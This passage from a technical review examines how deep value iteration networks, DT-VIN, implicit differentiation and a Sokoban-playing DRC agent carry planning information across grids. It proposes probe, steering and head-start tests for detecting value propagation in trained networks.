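| VIN | 30 | 98.8% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| VIN | 90 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPPN | 30 | 99.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| GPPN | 300 | 95.4% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 20.7% |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

The VIN with 90 layers fails on almost every route, including short ones, so it never learned the task. On 15×15 mazes, the same failure appeared between 60 and 80 layers. The VIN with 30 layers learned the task, but it can carry value at most 60 cells along a straight corridor, and most of the longest routes are probably longer than that.

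GPPN struggles on long routes for a different reason. With 300 layers it still solves 95.4% of the short routes, so its training worked, and its reach is far more than enough for the long ones, but it has not learned to use the extra layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that GPPN has too little planning structure and learns patterns that suit short routes. Training mostly on short routes also does little to push it toward a procedure that works over long distances.

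### Why deep VINs are hard to train

Nothing in a VIN keeps the size of the gradient roughly constant from one iteration to the next, and any shrinking or growth compounds with depth. At a factor of 0.9 per iteration, about 0.0002 of the gradient remains after 80 iterations, and at 1.1 it grows about 2,000-fold.

The maximum may add another difficulty, since only the winning channels receive gradient. Wang and colleagues measured the variety of winning channels by their entropy, which is zero when the same channel always wins. On 25×25 mazes, the VIN's entropy was 0.63 with 60 layers, 0.07 with 150 and 0.00 with 300. They argue that this lack of variety deprives most of the network of gradient. But the VINs with 150 and 300 layers had already failed to learn, so the low entropy could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

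Depth alone does not make a VIN collapse. In *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022) trained VINs with 80 iterations on 15×15 mazes without a collapse, using 3×3 kernels and a robot with four moves. The smaller kernels may explain the difference, since the VINs of Lee and colleagues also trained worse with large kernels.

### Shortcuts through a deep planner

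Highway VIN groups its layers into blocks, each starting with an ordinary VIN update. During training, the later layers in a block pick a channel at random for each cell instead of taking the maximum, so the gradient reaches channels that the maximum would never select. After training, these layers take the maximum.

At the end of the block, the network compares each later layer's value with the result of the ordinary update and keeps the larger. This comparison, called the filter gate, discards the effects of bad random choices. The network then takes a weighted average of the results from all the block's layers. Because the average includes the first layer directly, the gradient can skip the others. A network with 300 layers has 30 blocks of ten, so the gradient's shortest path back passes through about 30 updates.

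The filter gate is justified in exact value iteration. If the current values are no higher than the optimal ones, following arbitrary moves for a few steps cannot push them above the optimum, so keeping the larger value can only bring the estimate closer.

Shortcuts alone are not enough to train very deep VINs. Wang and colleagues also trained a VIN with averaging across layers but no random channels or filter gate. On 25×25 mazes, it solved 17.5% of the longest routes with 60 layers and 0.4% with 150, and it failed to learn at all with 180.

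Highway VIN's success rate on the longest routes, in contrast, kept rising with depth, from 20.7% with 60 layers to 75.4% with 150 and 90.1% with 300. Sixty layers can carry value at most 120 cells along a straight corridor, and the 60-layer network's usable distance was probably well short of that. The 300-layer network took a route of optimal length in only 81.1% of these mazes, nine points below its success rate. Its values are good enough to lead the robot to the goal but aren't exact, since exact values would make every successful route optimal.

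### Five thousand layers

Wang and colleagues' Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN), the planner with separate transition kernels for each cell, is much deeper. A single convolution layer reads the 3×3 patch of maze around each cell and produces four 3×3 transition kernels for it. This layer takes 324 weights, compared with 36 for four fixed kernels. Where there is a wall to the east, the kernel for moving east can put its weight on the centre, to represent a robot bumping into the wall and staying where it is.

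The weights in each kernel are positive and sum to one, so the total gradient from a cell's value stays the same as it passes back through a layer. Without this constraint, the gradients exploded.

The constraint also removes the discount, so the convergence guarantee for value iteration no longer applies. Something else must then make cells near the goal more valuable than distant ones. This could be a small negative reward for each step, or a goal that gives a reward at every iteration, since that reward starts adding to the values of closer cells sooner.

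The added training loss, called the adaptive highway loss, creates shorter paths for the gradient. If the shortest route in a training example has 25 moves, the loss compares the network's move with the expert's at layers 30, 40, 50 and so on up to the last. The error at layer 30 passes back through only 30 layers. The later comparisons train the network to keep the right answer after it first produces it. Applying the loss at every layer regardless of route length gave worse results than leaving it out, presumably because this penalizes wrong moves at layers too early for information about the goal to have arrived.

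Wang and colleagues tested mazes of 15×15, 25×25, 35×35 and 100×100 cells, with four possible moves. DT-VIN solved nearly every maze in the three smaller sizes. On 35×35 mazes, Highway VIN solved 90.7% of routes of up to 100 moves and 54.4% of routes of 200 to 300 moves. The table gives success rates on the 100×100 mazes, with each network at its best depth.

| 100×100 mazes | Layers | 1–600 moves | 600–1,200 moves | 1,200–1,800 moves |
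|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 600 | 45.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPPN | 600 | 75.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Highway VIN | 600 | 69.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DT-VIN | 5,000 | 99.98% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

A reach of 99 cells covers a 100×100 maze, and all of these networks had at least six times that. The other networks still failed on long routes, which again shows that enough reach for information about the goal to arrive does little to ensure success. The comparison is not entirely even, because GPPN needed too much memory to run with 5,000 layers. The VIN and Highway VIN ran at that depth but performed worse than with 600.

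Depth and the new kernels only work together. The fixed-kernel version that did so much worse had 600 layers and the added loss. With the new kernels, a 300-layer network did much better than a 100-layer one on 200-move routes, and the best results on 300-move routes took 600 layers. These results are what one would expect from value iteration, because a 100-layer network that passes value through neighbouring cells with 3×3 kernels cannot carry it along most 200-move routes.

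However, the added loss builds in part of this pattern. It is based on the assumption that value needs one layer per move, and it never penalizes intermediate layers for failing to produce a correct move earlier than that. If DT-VIN needs about as many layers as the route has moves, this is therefore weaker evidence about what training produces on its own than the same result in Highway VIN would be.

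The work appeared at a 2025 conference with further tests on robot control and lunar rover routes. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chen, 2026) extends VINs to grids that the robot can only partly observe. The network marks informative locations as well as rewarding ones, and is designed to handle uncertainty rather than to increase depth.

### Solving for the final values directly

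Ordinary training stores every intermediate map so that the gradient can pass back through all of them. For 600 layers on 35×35 mazes, a VIN needed 4.2 GB of memory, DT-VIN 53 GB and GPPN 182 GB. Zhao and colleagues avoid this cost by treating the final value map as the solution of an equation. If $f$ is one iteration, $r$ the reward map and $\theta$ the weights, the final values satisfy

$$v^*=f(v^*,r,\theta)$$

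A map that satisfies this equation is a fixed point, because another iteration leaves it unchanged. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\frac{\partial v^*}{\partial\theta}=\Big(I-\frac{\partial f}{\partial v^*}\Big)^{-1}\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The formula uses only the final map, so the network can discard all the earlier ones. This method is called implicit differentiation.

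Suppose there is only one cell, with a single value *v*, and each iteration replaces *v* with *r* + 0.9*v*. The fixed point is 10*r*, so a small increase in *r* raises the final value by ten times as much. The formula gives the same factor, 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Passing the gradient back through ten iterations that start from *v* = 0 would give only 6.5.

On a full map the matrix is too large to invert directly, so the method finds the gradient by a second iteration. Zhao and colleagues found that about 15 of these backward iterations were enough on maps from 15×15 to 49×49 cells, even with 80 forward iterations. Fifteen backward iterations through one 3×3 convolution can carry an error signal only 15 cells, and many routes are much longer. A network can therefore learn from short-range error signals a local rule that works over long distances.

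The benefits depended on the planner. With ordinary training, a convolutional variant of GPPN ran out of the available 11 GB of memory on 49×49 maps. With the implicit method, it solved nearly all of those maps, and nearly all 75×75 maps when it ran 120 forward iterations. On a two-jointed robot arm task with a 36×36 grid of joint angles, the implicit method raised this planner's average success rate from 70.6% to 93.6%.

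The implicit method did not help the VIN. Its average on the arm task fell from 74.8% to 56.3%, with large variation between runs, and on 75×75 maps neither version of the VIN achieved a meaningful success rate. If long gradients had been the VIN's only problem, the implicit method should have fixed it. Together with the failure of fixed kernels in the 600-layer tests of DT-VIN, this suggests that the VIN's fixed kernels also limit its performance.

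The implicit method also needs the forward iterations to converge, and learned weights do not guarantee that they will. If the one-cell example used 1.1 instead of 0.9, the equation would still have a solution, −10*r*, but iterations starting from zero would move farther and farther from it. When Zhao and colleagues stopped after about ten forward iterations, performance dropped more than with ordinary training, because the formula used a map that was not yet a fixed point.

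### The reach of DRC(3,3)

The DRC's convolutions are also 3×3, so each carries information one square. Each move of DRC(3,3) contains nine of them in sequence, which reach

$$3\ \text{layers}\times3\ \text{ticks}\times\frac{3-1}{2}=9\ \text{squares}$$

The layers that encode the image add about one more square. The network keeps its state between moves, so the reach grows by nine squares with every move, including moves when an experimenter forces it to wait.

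A change that starts in one layer of the DRC returns to that layer fastest by passing once through the stack, so its effects can spread within the layer by at most three squares per tick. Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on 10×10 boards, where no two squares are more than nine apart, so its kernels can carry information from any square to any other before the first move. But if the network extends a route square by square around walls and boxes, a long route could take several moves to complete.

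This calculation leaves out the pooling step, which carries information across the whole board at every tick. The nine-square limit therefore doesn't apply to the DRC as a whole. The pooled averages and maxima contain little detail, though, because each layer reduces the board to 64 numbers.

Local kernels are enough for good play on these boards, since the DRC eventually did as well without pooling. Networks trained with pooling might still rely on it, and one could test this by replacing the pooled numbers in a trained network with those from another level. On very large levels, the strength of a signal may matter more than how far it travels, since Taufeeque and colleagues saw activations fade there.

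### Linking iterations to route length

If a trained network solves routes of up to 20 moves after 10 iterations and up to 40 moves after 20 iterations, that is good evidence that something travels through the network in steps, at about two moves per iteration. If the network could use information from the whole map at once, we would not expect the length of the routes it can solve to double when the number of iterations doubles.

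But longer routes also tend to have more junctions, so they might also take more iterations in a network that corrects a rough plan everywhere at once. A single winding corridor without junctions would separate these explanations, because if the limit still depended on the corridor's length, junctions could not be the reason. Folding the corridor so that its two ends lie side by side would then show whether information follows the open route or crosses the walls. If the network uses pooling, which can carry information across the whole maze, one would also have to block that path before attributing the result to local kernels.

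Finding no link would be weaker evidence than finding one. GPPN passes information only between nearby cells, yet its success on long routes did not improve when Wang and colleagues added layers.

Even an exact link between the number of iterations and the distance a network can plan over does not establish what kind of information is travelling. With 3×3 kernels, values and stored directions can advance along a corridor at the same pace. A simple mark that a cell is connected to the goal can also advance at that pace, and it is enough for planning if the network remembers which neighbour was marked first. A network using any of the three would fail at the same distance and recover with the same number of extra iterations.

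## Signs that would identify value propagation in a trained network

Values, marks and directions can all spread at the same pace, but they differ in what each cell stores and in which route the network chooses when two are possible. An experimenter can therefore predict what value iteration and other procedures should each leave in the activations.

### Value iteration and its rivals

Breadth-first search marks every cell one step from the goal, then every cell two steps away, and so on, and each cell can keep its step count. Plan extension stores a route of planned moves and lengthens it one square at a time, forward or backward, as Taufeeque and colleagues describe for a Sokoban agent. Dead-end filling repeatedly blocks the ends of blind alleys until only the route between start and goal remains. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba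 Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) reports a maze network whose answers closely match those of dead-end filling.

| | What each cell stores | Where spreading starts | At a junction | Away from the chosen route | Does the final state depend on the starting activations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | A graded value | The goal and any other reward or cost | The best sum of reward and discounted value wins | Correct values wherever the goal is reachable | No, after enough updates |
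| Breadth-first wavefront | A mark or step count | The goal | The first arrival wins | Marks or counts wherever the wave has passed | Yes if cells keep their first mark, no if they keep recounting |
| Plan extension | A direction and its strength | Both ends of the route | The strongest direction suppresses the others | Fragments of abandoned routes, or nothing | Yes |
| Dead-end filling | Open or blocked | Every dead end except the start and the goal | The junction fills once all exits but one are blocked | Blocked cells and any leftover loops | Yes, because a filled cell stays filled |

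A trained network may mix these procedures or run a rough version of one. Value iteration and step counting are also closely related. If every cell keeps resetting its count to one more than the smallest count among its neighbours, it performs a Bellman backup with a reward of −1 per step and no discount. If a network has only had to find shortest routes, its choices alone may not show which of the two it uses.

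### A loop with two routes

Suppose a robot is in a maze of ten open squares that form a ring around two wall squares. The goal is four moves away in one direction and six in the other. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and the discount is 0.9. Value iteration gives the first move of the short route a value of 0.9³ = 0.729 and the first move of the long route a value of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590. Breadth-first search finds distances of four and six steps. Both methods select the short route, so this maze cannot distinguish them. Plan extension would normally select it too, because a short route takes fewer extensions to complete.

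Dead-end filling, by contrast, leaves both routes around the ring open, because every square has two open neighbours and there is nothing to fill. A network that relied on this procedure would output the whole ring unless it also had another rule for choosing between the routes.

A penalty of 0.5 for entering the second square of the short route would distinguish values from step counts. The robot would incur it on its second move, so the short route would be worth 0.729 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.279. A robot using value iteration would then switch to the long route, while one counting steps would still take the short route.

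The switch should also happen at a particular moment. If all values start at zero, the Q-values of the robot's two moves develop as follows.

| Update | Towards the short route | Towards the long route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.279 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.279 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.279 | 0.590 |
| 7 | 0.279 | 0.590 |
| 8 | 0.478 | 0.590 |

After four or five updates, value has not yet reached the robot along the long route, so the robot would take the short route despite its penalty. From the sixth update on, it would take the long route. A robot that only counted steps would take the short route throughout.

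The late rise to 0.478 occurs because a Bellman backup values a move by the best possible behaviour after it. After one step along the short route, the robot's best option is to turn back before the costly square and go the long way, so that first step is worth 0.9² × 0.590. The target for a probe of this move's settled Q-value should therefore be 0.478, although walking the short route to its end is worth only 0.279.

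A change of route does not prove value iteration. Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that doesn't discount costs, would also change routes once the extra cost exceeded the cost of two steps. The discount distinguishes the two. Under value iteration, later costs count for less, so the smallest cost that makes the robot switch is about 0.139 on the first step of the short route, 0.154 on the second and 0.171 on the third. Without a discount, all three thresholds would be equal.

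Costs can also show whether a network evaluates squares off its chosen route. If entering the last square before the goal on the long route carries the 0.5 cost instead, the robot's choice and both its Q-values stay the same. But the value of the square two moves from the goal on that route should fall from 0.9 to 0.478, because the best plan from there is now to walk away from the goal and around the whole ring. Value iteration makes this correction even though the robot will never stand there, while a procedure that finds only the robot's route need not make it.

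All these cost tests require a network trained with such costs. A network trained only with walls and goals has no input that represents costly ground, so if it ignores an unfamiliar marking, that is not evidence against value iteration.

### The head-start test

Lee and colleagues note that value iteration converges to the same result from any starting values. This allows a test that doesn't need step costs. In the plain loop, an experimenter can wall off the short route right beside the goal, let the network run until its activations settle, and then remove the wall without resetting them, so that the long route has a head start.

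Under value iteration, the reopened square gets a value of 1 at the next update. The change reaches the robot's square at the fourth update, raising its value from 0.590 to 0.729, and the short route replaces the long one. A process that commits to the first route it completes would keep the long route no matter how many more steps it ran, much as the Sokoban agent of Taufeeque and colleagues did in a similar experiment.

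The DRC suits this test because it keeps its activations between moves. With a VIN, the experimenter would have to write the head start into the value map.

Starting values can affect value iteration for many sweeps. The bound on its error also limits the difference between two runs on the same maze from different starting values. With a discount of 0.9, a sweep may remove only a tenth of that difference, so as much as 39% may remain after 9 sweeps and about 0.5% after 50. With a discount of 0.99, as much as 61% may remain after 50 sweeps.

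Starting values that are too high cause the delay. A value that is too low is corrected once the true value arrives from the goal, but neighbouring squares with inflated values keep renewing each other, since each takes 0.9 times the other's value. Suppose an experimenter sets the first square of the long route to 2 and every other square to zero. After nine updates the robot's square still holds 2 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.775, instead of the correct 0.729, which it holds from the tenth update on. An experimenter who stopped at nine might conclude that the starting values never stop affecting the network.

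The rate at which an inflated value fades per update provides another check. If value moves one square per update, the same discount sets both this rate and how much values fall from one square to the next. Activations that fall by a tenth per square but lose half of an inflated value per update would not fit exact backups.

In *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) propose a score that uses a similar idea and requires no knowledge of what the activations mean. They run a network on two inputs until it settles, then run each input again starting from the other's final activations. The score measures how closely each input returns to its original final state, with 1 for a perfect match. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 solved every maze, and one with a score of 0.32 solved 87%. They then searched for the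 most damaging starting activations they could find. With these, the first network still solved every maze, while the second solved none.

A perfect score does not show that a network uses value iteration, because step counts that cells keep recomputing also stop depending on their starting values. Knutson and colleagues point out that earlier studies of these networks used only mazes without loops, where a single route joins any two squares. Those mazes also do not test competition between routes.

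It can also be unclear what counts as a final state. Knutson and colleagues found that on most mazes, one network's activations ended up alternating between two states while its answer stayed correct. Single snapshots from two runs of such a network could differ only because the runs were out of step, so the comparison should cover several consecutive iterations.

### The limits of probes

Even if a probe can read the distance to the goal from every cell's activations, the network may not use those distances to plan. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a probe does not show whether a network depends on the information it contains.

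Distance to the goal is especially easy for a probe to find. On an open map, it follows from the coordinates of the cell and the goal, so a probe may be able to work it out if the network passes the goal's position around. A convolutional network can encode distance even with random weights, because how strongly a cell has responded to the goal may depend on how far away it is. Test mazes should therefore include many cells that are close to the goal in a straight line but far from it by the open route.

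#### Controls for what the probe learns

*Excess Separability* (2026) notes in a summary of the literature that a large enough probe can recover anything computable from the input. A probe's accuracy therefore means little without a baseline. Distance is computable from the map, so a sufficiently powerful probe could solve the maze itself. A simple linear probe reduces this risk.

Training the same probe on the raw input shows how much the probe can do without the network. Bush and colleagues did this in Sokoban, and probes trained on the agent's activations did far better than those trained on the raw input. Using a 3×3 patch instead of a single square barely improved the activation probes but improved the raw-input probes a lot. The network had apparently already gathered the relevant information at each square.

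Another control trains the probe on random labels to measure how accurate it can become by memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a study of language models, this control identified six cases in which a probe would otherwise have appeared to decode the answer.

Probing an untrained network with the same architecture shows how much of a probe's success is due to learning. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) found that probes recovered every chemical property tested about as well from a randomly initialised network as from the trained one. For drug-likeness, the scores differed by no more than 0.005. They attribute this to the architecture and the input features. In a maze network, this control would detect distance information that comes from repeated convolution alone.

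#### Information that a network does not use

A probe can pass its controls and still decode information that has little effect on behaviour. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three language models as the models navigated 5×5 grids. The probes estimated the distance remaining after each possible move, given only the walls revealed so far. They identified the best move in about 98% of states or more, and did well even where walls forced a detour and a distance that ignored them would mislead. Yet the models picked a worse move than the one the probe identified in 34 to 58% of states, depending on the model.

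A researcher might find an accurate map of distances in a maze network even if that map had little effect on the network's moves, so finding one would be only weak evidence of value propagation. Failing to find one would also be weak evidence against it. *Excess Separability* points out that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly readable at the place examined. *Steerable but Not Decodable* reports ten combinations of model and task in which researchers could steer a model with a direction in its activations, but two standard readout methods could not find the answer there. A stronger nonlinear probe found it in five of the ten.

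### Following a change through the grid

Changing a network's activations and observing the effect on its behaviour shows whether the network uses them. When Luo and colleagues pushed activations along the probe's direction, the models' choices hardly changed. A direction estimated from pairs of observations, with the same square blocked in one and free in the other, worked better. Using it to steer each decision towards the move the probe favoured raised the smallest model's success rate from 14% to 30%. This suggests that, for a maze network, the change to apply should be estimated from how the activations differ when the maze is altered, rather than taken from a probe's weights.

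Steering experiments need a comparison with random changes of the same size, because random changes can also produce the intended behavior. Bush and colleagues used their probes' directions to steer the Sokoban agent onto a longer walking route, and in the third layer this worked in 98.8% of trials. Random directions worked in 27.8%, though the rate varied widely between directions.

In a maze, one can predict how a change to one square's value will spread, as well as whether the robot will change its route. Suppose value iteration has settled in a corridor, and the square three moves from the goal has its value raised from 0.81 to 0.91. At the next update this square returns to 0.81, because the backup recomputes it from its neighbours. In the same update, the next square away from the goal rises by 0.09. The square after that rises by 0.081 one update later, and each square returns to its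 original value the update after it rises. The change travels away from the goal at one square per update and shrinks by a tenth at each step. Squares nearer the goal do not change, because their best move still leads towards it.

The rival procedures respond differently. In breadth-first search, if cells keep their first mark, an extra mark spreads in both directions and stays. In plan extension, an added move can lengthen the route at both ends. In dead-end filling, blocking one corridor square turns both its neighbours into dead ends, so the filling spreads both ways to the next junctions and never reverses.

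A gated network might retain the change for several ticks and blur the pulse, so the pulse's direction and speed are better evidence than its exact shape. A random change of the same size should not produce the same pattern. If the altered square is in a sealed room, the change should not spread outside the room unless the network also carries information through walls or by pooling.

Experimenters can also follow the wavefront without altering the network, by comparing each cell's state at every iteration with its final state. *NeuralSolver* (2024) includes maps of this kind for a recurrent network. The network's final choice became correct only after the cells around the player had settled. In one maze, the cells still changing at iteration 90 traced the best path from the player to the goal. Value iteration alone should not produce this pattern, since cells near the goal should settle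 first whether or not they are on the path, so a separate process may mark the route.

### A trained VIN as a positive control

If all these tests fail to find values in a DRC, either the DRC does not compute them or the tests cannot detect them. Running the same tests on a trained VIN, where the values are easy to locate, would help distinguish these cases. If the tests miss the values there too, their failure on the DRC is little evidence that it does not compute values. A reactive convolutional network trained on the same maps can serve as a negative control, since tests that also find value propagation in that network are too lenient.

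Researchers already check interpretability methods on transformers that run known algorithms, such as those compiled by Lindner and colleagues. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) pairs 121 programs with transformers that implement them. People had to write many of the programs because GPT-4-turbo, a leading model at the time, got only 57 of 101 test programs right. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes another approach, in which training forces an otherwise conventional network to follow a chosen explanation. *InterpBench* uses a method of this kind to produce transformers that run a known algorithm but have weights like those of ordinary trained networks.

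A VIN is a less certain reference than these networks because its learned rewards and transitions need not match the true ones, as Tamar and colleagues acknowledge. Its values can also differ from the true values, for example by being high inside walls. A probe trained to predict true values might therefore fail on a VIN even if the probing method works.

It is better to ask separately whether the method recovers the VIN's own value map, which can be read directly, and whether that map matches exact value iteration. A VIN with hand-set weights avoids any mismatch on open grids because its backups there are exact, but its weights are as artificial as those of a compiled transformer. The maze network that Pang and Werbos trained on true distances is another possible control, but it is unclear how the network computes those distances.

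A VIN may also be too easy a test, because it keeps its values in a single grid, whereas a DRC has many channels to search. One could make the test harder by using an invertible matrix to mix the VIN's value map with unrelated numbers across 32 channels, and undoing the mixture inside each update. The VIN would make the same moves, but finding its values would require a search.

The head-start test also needs adjusting for a trained VIN, because its kernels may not shrink differences by a tenth per iteration. Instead of 0.9, the bound should use the largest sum of absolute weights in any one transition kernel. If that sum is 0.95, up to 8% of a head start may remain after 50 iterations. If it is above 1, the bound no longer guarantees that a head start will shrink, and a VIN that spreads values could fail the test. A freely trained network that learned an equally imperfect version of value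 iteration could fail for the same reason, so a lasting head start is much stronger evidence against exact value iteration than against a learned approximation.

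## What a Sokoban agent passes from square to square

In Sokoban, the player must push every box onto a target. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull boxes. The DRC's training levels have four boxes, four targets and an 8×8 playing area surrounded by walls.

Sokoban suits the tests of the previous section because a plan for a box is a direction for each square that the box will cross. Bush and colleagues used probes to look for such plans inside DRC(3,3) networks, and Taufeeque and colleagues then traced the plans to particular channels and weights. In these networks, planned directions spread across the board much as values spread in value iteration, but they start from different places and compete by different rules.

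### Reading plans with probes

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million moves, then used linear probes to try to predict two things about every square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each prediction has five possible answers, the four directions and "never". Each probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds for a square, so it has only 160 weights. A probe that always answered "never" would be right on most squares, so the researchers scored the probes with an average that counts all five answers equally.

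The comparison with raw-input probes in the previous section showed that the network had computed most of this information itself. Arrows drawn from the probes' predictions also formed connected paths, usually from a particular box to a particular target. The plans for boxes contained fewer mistakes than the plans for the agent's own movement, and later moves almost always corrected the mistakes.

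To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Without interference, the agent took the short route. They then added the probe's direction for "never" at the squares of the short route and, at a single square, its direction for the first step of the long route. The network had to compute the rest of the long route itself. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, with the rate for random directions of the same size in brackets.

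| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long walk for the agent | 94.6% (33.7%) | 90.1% (29.8%) | 98.8% (27.8%) |
| Long route for a box | 56.2% (31.5%) | 72.7% (30.9%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The third-layer result for boxes is the most convincing, although its 80.6% rate is not the highest in the table. Random changes almost never sent a box the long way, but sent the agent the long way in more than a quarter of trials. In the first layer, the gap for boxes is less than twice the spread between random directions.

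Networks saved during training give further evidence that the plans matter. Bush and colleagues saved the network every million moves for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read plans from a saved network, the more extra levels it solved when given time to compute before moving.

### Growth from both ends

Using the probes, Bush and colleagues also saw plans form in the first few ticks. Several routes grew at once, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until they joined. This pattern resembles bidirectional search, a standard way to speed up planning. On a route of 12 pushes, value spreading from the target takes 12 sweeps to reach the box, while two chains that start at opposite ends and each grow by one square per update meet after six updates.

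Their corridor experiment gives a rough estimate of the speed. Each level had a box and a target at the far end of a corridor, and another target at the entrance with a box next to it. Pushing the nearby box onto that target looks attractive but seals the corridor. To solve at least half of the levels, the agent needed no extra time when the corridor was 2 squares long and three extra moves of waiting when it was 14. At three ticks per move, twelve more squares took about nine more ticks, or a little over one square per tick. The probes showed the agent's planned path growing back from the far end, and the plan to seal the corridor disappeared once the path reached the entrance.

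Values could produce this link between time and distance as well as directions could.

In other handmade levels, the network's plans still joined boxes to targets when there were five or six boxes, and even when Bush and colleagues had removed the agent. In some of the levels without an agent, the finished plan later vanished although the board had not changed, which would not happen to a settled value map.

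Plans also changed when two boxes were heading for the same target, or when the agent could not get behind a box to push it. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor, where it would have cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the network planned a longer route for the box. These examples suggest that the network rejects bad plans, but probes alone cannot show how it does so.

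### Channels for directions

In *Interpreting learned search*, the first version of their path-channel study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in a different DRC(3,3), trained for two billion moves. They inspected all 96 of its channels, 32 in each layer, by hand. Twenty channels hold planned box pushes, each in one of the four directions. If such a channel is strongly active at a square, the agent will push a box on that square in the channel's direction. Ten channels do the same for the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels.

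Eight of the other 37 channels mark targets, boxes or the agent. Another eight pick out the next move and pass it to the output, and the remaining 21 have no clear meaning.

The network has separate short-term and long-term channels, so a square can store two directions when two boxes cross it in different directions. The short-term channels are most accurate for roughly the next ten moves, while the long-term ones hold later pushes. After the first box has crossed, the stored push for the second moves into a short-term channel. This lets the plan reach far ahead, and Taufeeque and colleagues found in their 2024 paper that it predicts actions about 50 steps in advance.

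Two tests support the labels. In the first, Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels at 10,000 moments of play to try to change the agent's next move. Editing the box channels worked in 86.3% of cases, and editing the agent channels in 53.2%. The agent channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the experiment did not exclude moments when it was. Edits based on their earlier probes worked in 82.5% of cases for boxes and 20.7% for the agent.

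The second test examines where the network keeps its plan between moves. At every move, the contents of some channels are replaced with what the network would have computed from the previous image alone, starting with an empty memory. This removes anything built up over earlier moves but leaves the short-term computation intact. Resetting the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, and resetting the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Part of that difference could come from resetting more channels, but resetting 37 path channels chosen at random still cut the solve rate by 41.3%.

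The plan depends little on the part of an LSTM designed for long-term storage. Replacing the forget gate with its average value lowered performance by only 2.7%, and doing the same to the memory carried over from the previous move lowered it by 21.3%. Replacing any of the other gates, or the layers' outputs, with their averages left the network unable to solve any puzzles. Most of the plan survives because the convolutions at each tick read the previous output and write it again.

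### How a route grows

The first convolutions start the plan. In a channel that means "push right", they activate a few squares to the right of a box and a few squares to the left of a target, because a box pushed right moves through the squares to its right and reaches a target from the left.

Extension kernels then lengthen these fragments. Stripped of its gates and duplicate channels, the update for "push right" looks roughly like this:

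$$r(x,y)\leftarrow\phi\Big(w_0\,r(x,y)+w_1\big[r(x-1,y)+r(x+1,y)\big]+w_2\,t(x,y)-w_3\,c(x,y)+b(x,y)\Big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the strength of the plan to push a box right from square $(x,y)$, and φ keeps the result within a limited range. The $w_0$ term keeps the existing plan. In the $w_1$ term, $r(x-1,y)$ extends a route forward, because a box pushed right from the western neighbour lands on this square and can continue right. $r(x+1,y)$ extends a route backward, because a box must reach the eastern neighbour before it can leave, and a push right from this square can put it there.

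The term $t(x,y)$ collects routes that arrive or continue by a turn, such as a push up from the square below. Its weight $w_2$ is smaller than $w_1$, so routes run straight until something stops them. The $w_3$ term subtracts $c(x,y)$, the combined strength of the other directions at the same square. The term $b(x,y)$ carries information from the map and is negative at walls and other places where a route should stop.

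These kernels contain part of a transition model, because they link each push to the square where the box ends up, as a VIN's transition kernels do. But the DRC's kernels also link that square back to the push, and they favor going straight. This preference doesn't describe where boxes can move, but it is sensible because the agent must walk round to another side of a box to turn it, which takes at least two extra moves.

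When a box moves, the new image removes the completed part of the box's plan. Other channels copy the box's route into a route for the agent, shifted by one square because the agent stands behind the box. They also add the path the agent takes to reach the box's starting position.

### Pruning a dead end

A route that grows straight ahead sometimes reaches a dead end. Taufeeque and colleagues followed one case on a 20×20 level. A chain growing back from the target came to a junction where it could continue straight up or turn. The straight extension was stronger, so the chain went up, turned at a wall and continued until it met another wall.

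At that wall the channel became strongly negative. The weights that extend a route also pass on negative values, so the negative signal ran back along the new branch and weakened it. At the junction, the other direction was no longer suppressed, and the chain grew that way instead until it joined the route growing from the box. When the researchers reversed the sign of the negative activations near the wall, the branch survived and the plan ran through the wall.

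They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where a planned square had lost more than half of its activation in one step and a neighbouring square's activation had been negative beforehand. Making the neighbour's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to the other uses of negative activations in short-term channels, including the competition between directions.

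The figures probably overstate how often the negative signal was the cause. Flipping a negative number to positive removes the negative signal but also adds a positive one, which could keep the planned square active by ordinary extension. Setting the neighbour's value to zero would have been a cleaner test. The single level is better evidence in one respect, because the intervention there changed the whole route, not just the adjacent square.

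It is also unclear whether this mechanism explains all the rejected plans that Bush and colleagues saw. The mechanism starts from an obstacle in the box's way, but in several of their examples the box's path was open and the agent could not reach the side it would have to push from.

### Competition between directions

If two routes for a box are equally good, the network has to select one. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes appeared at the first tick, with "down" slightly stronger, and within two moves "down" had suppressed "right". When they set the weights between the two directions to zero, both routes stayed active.

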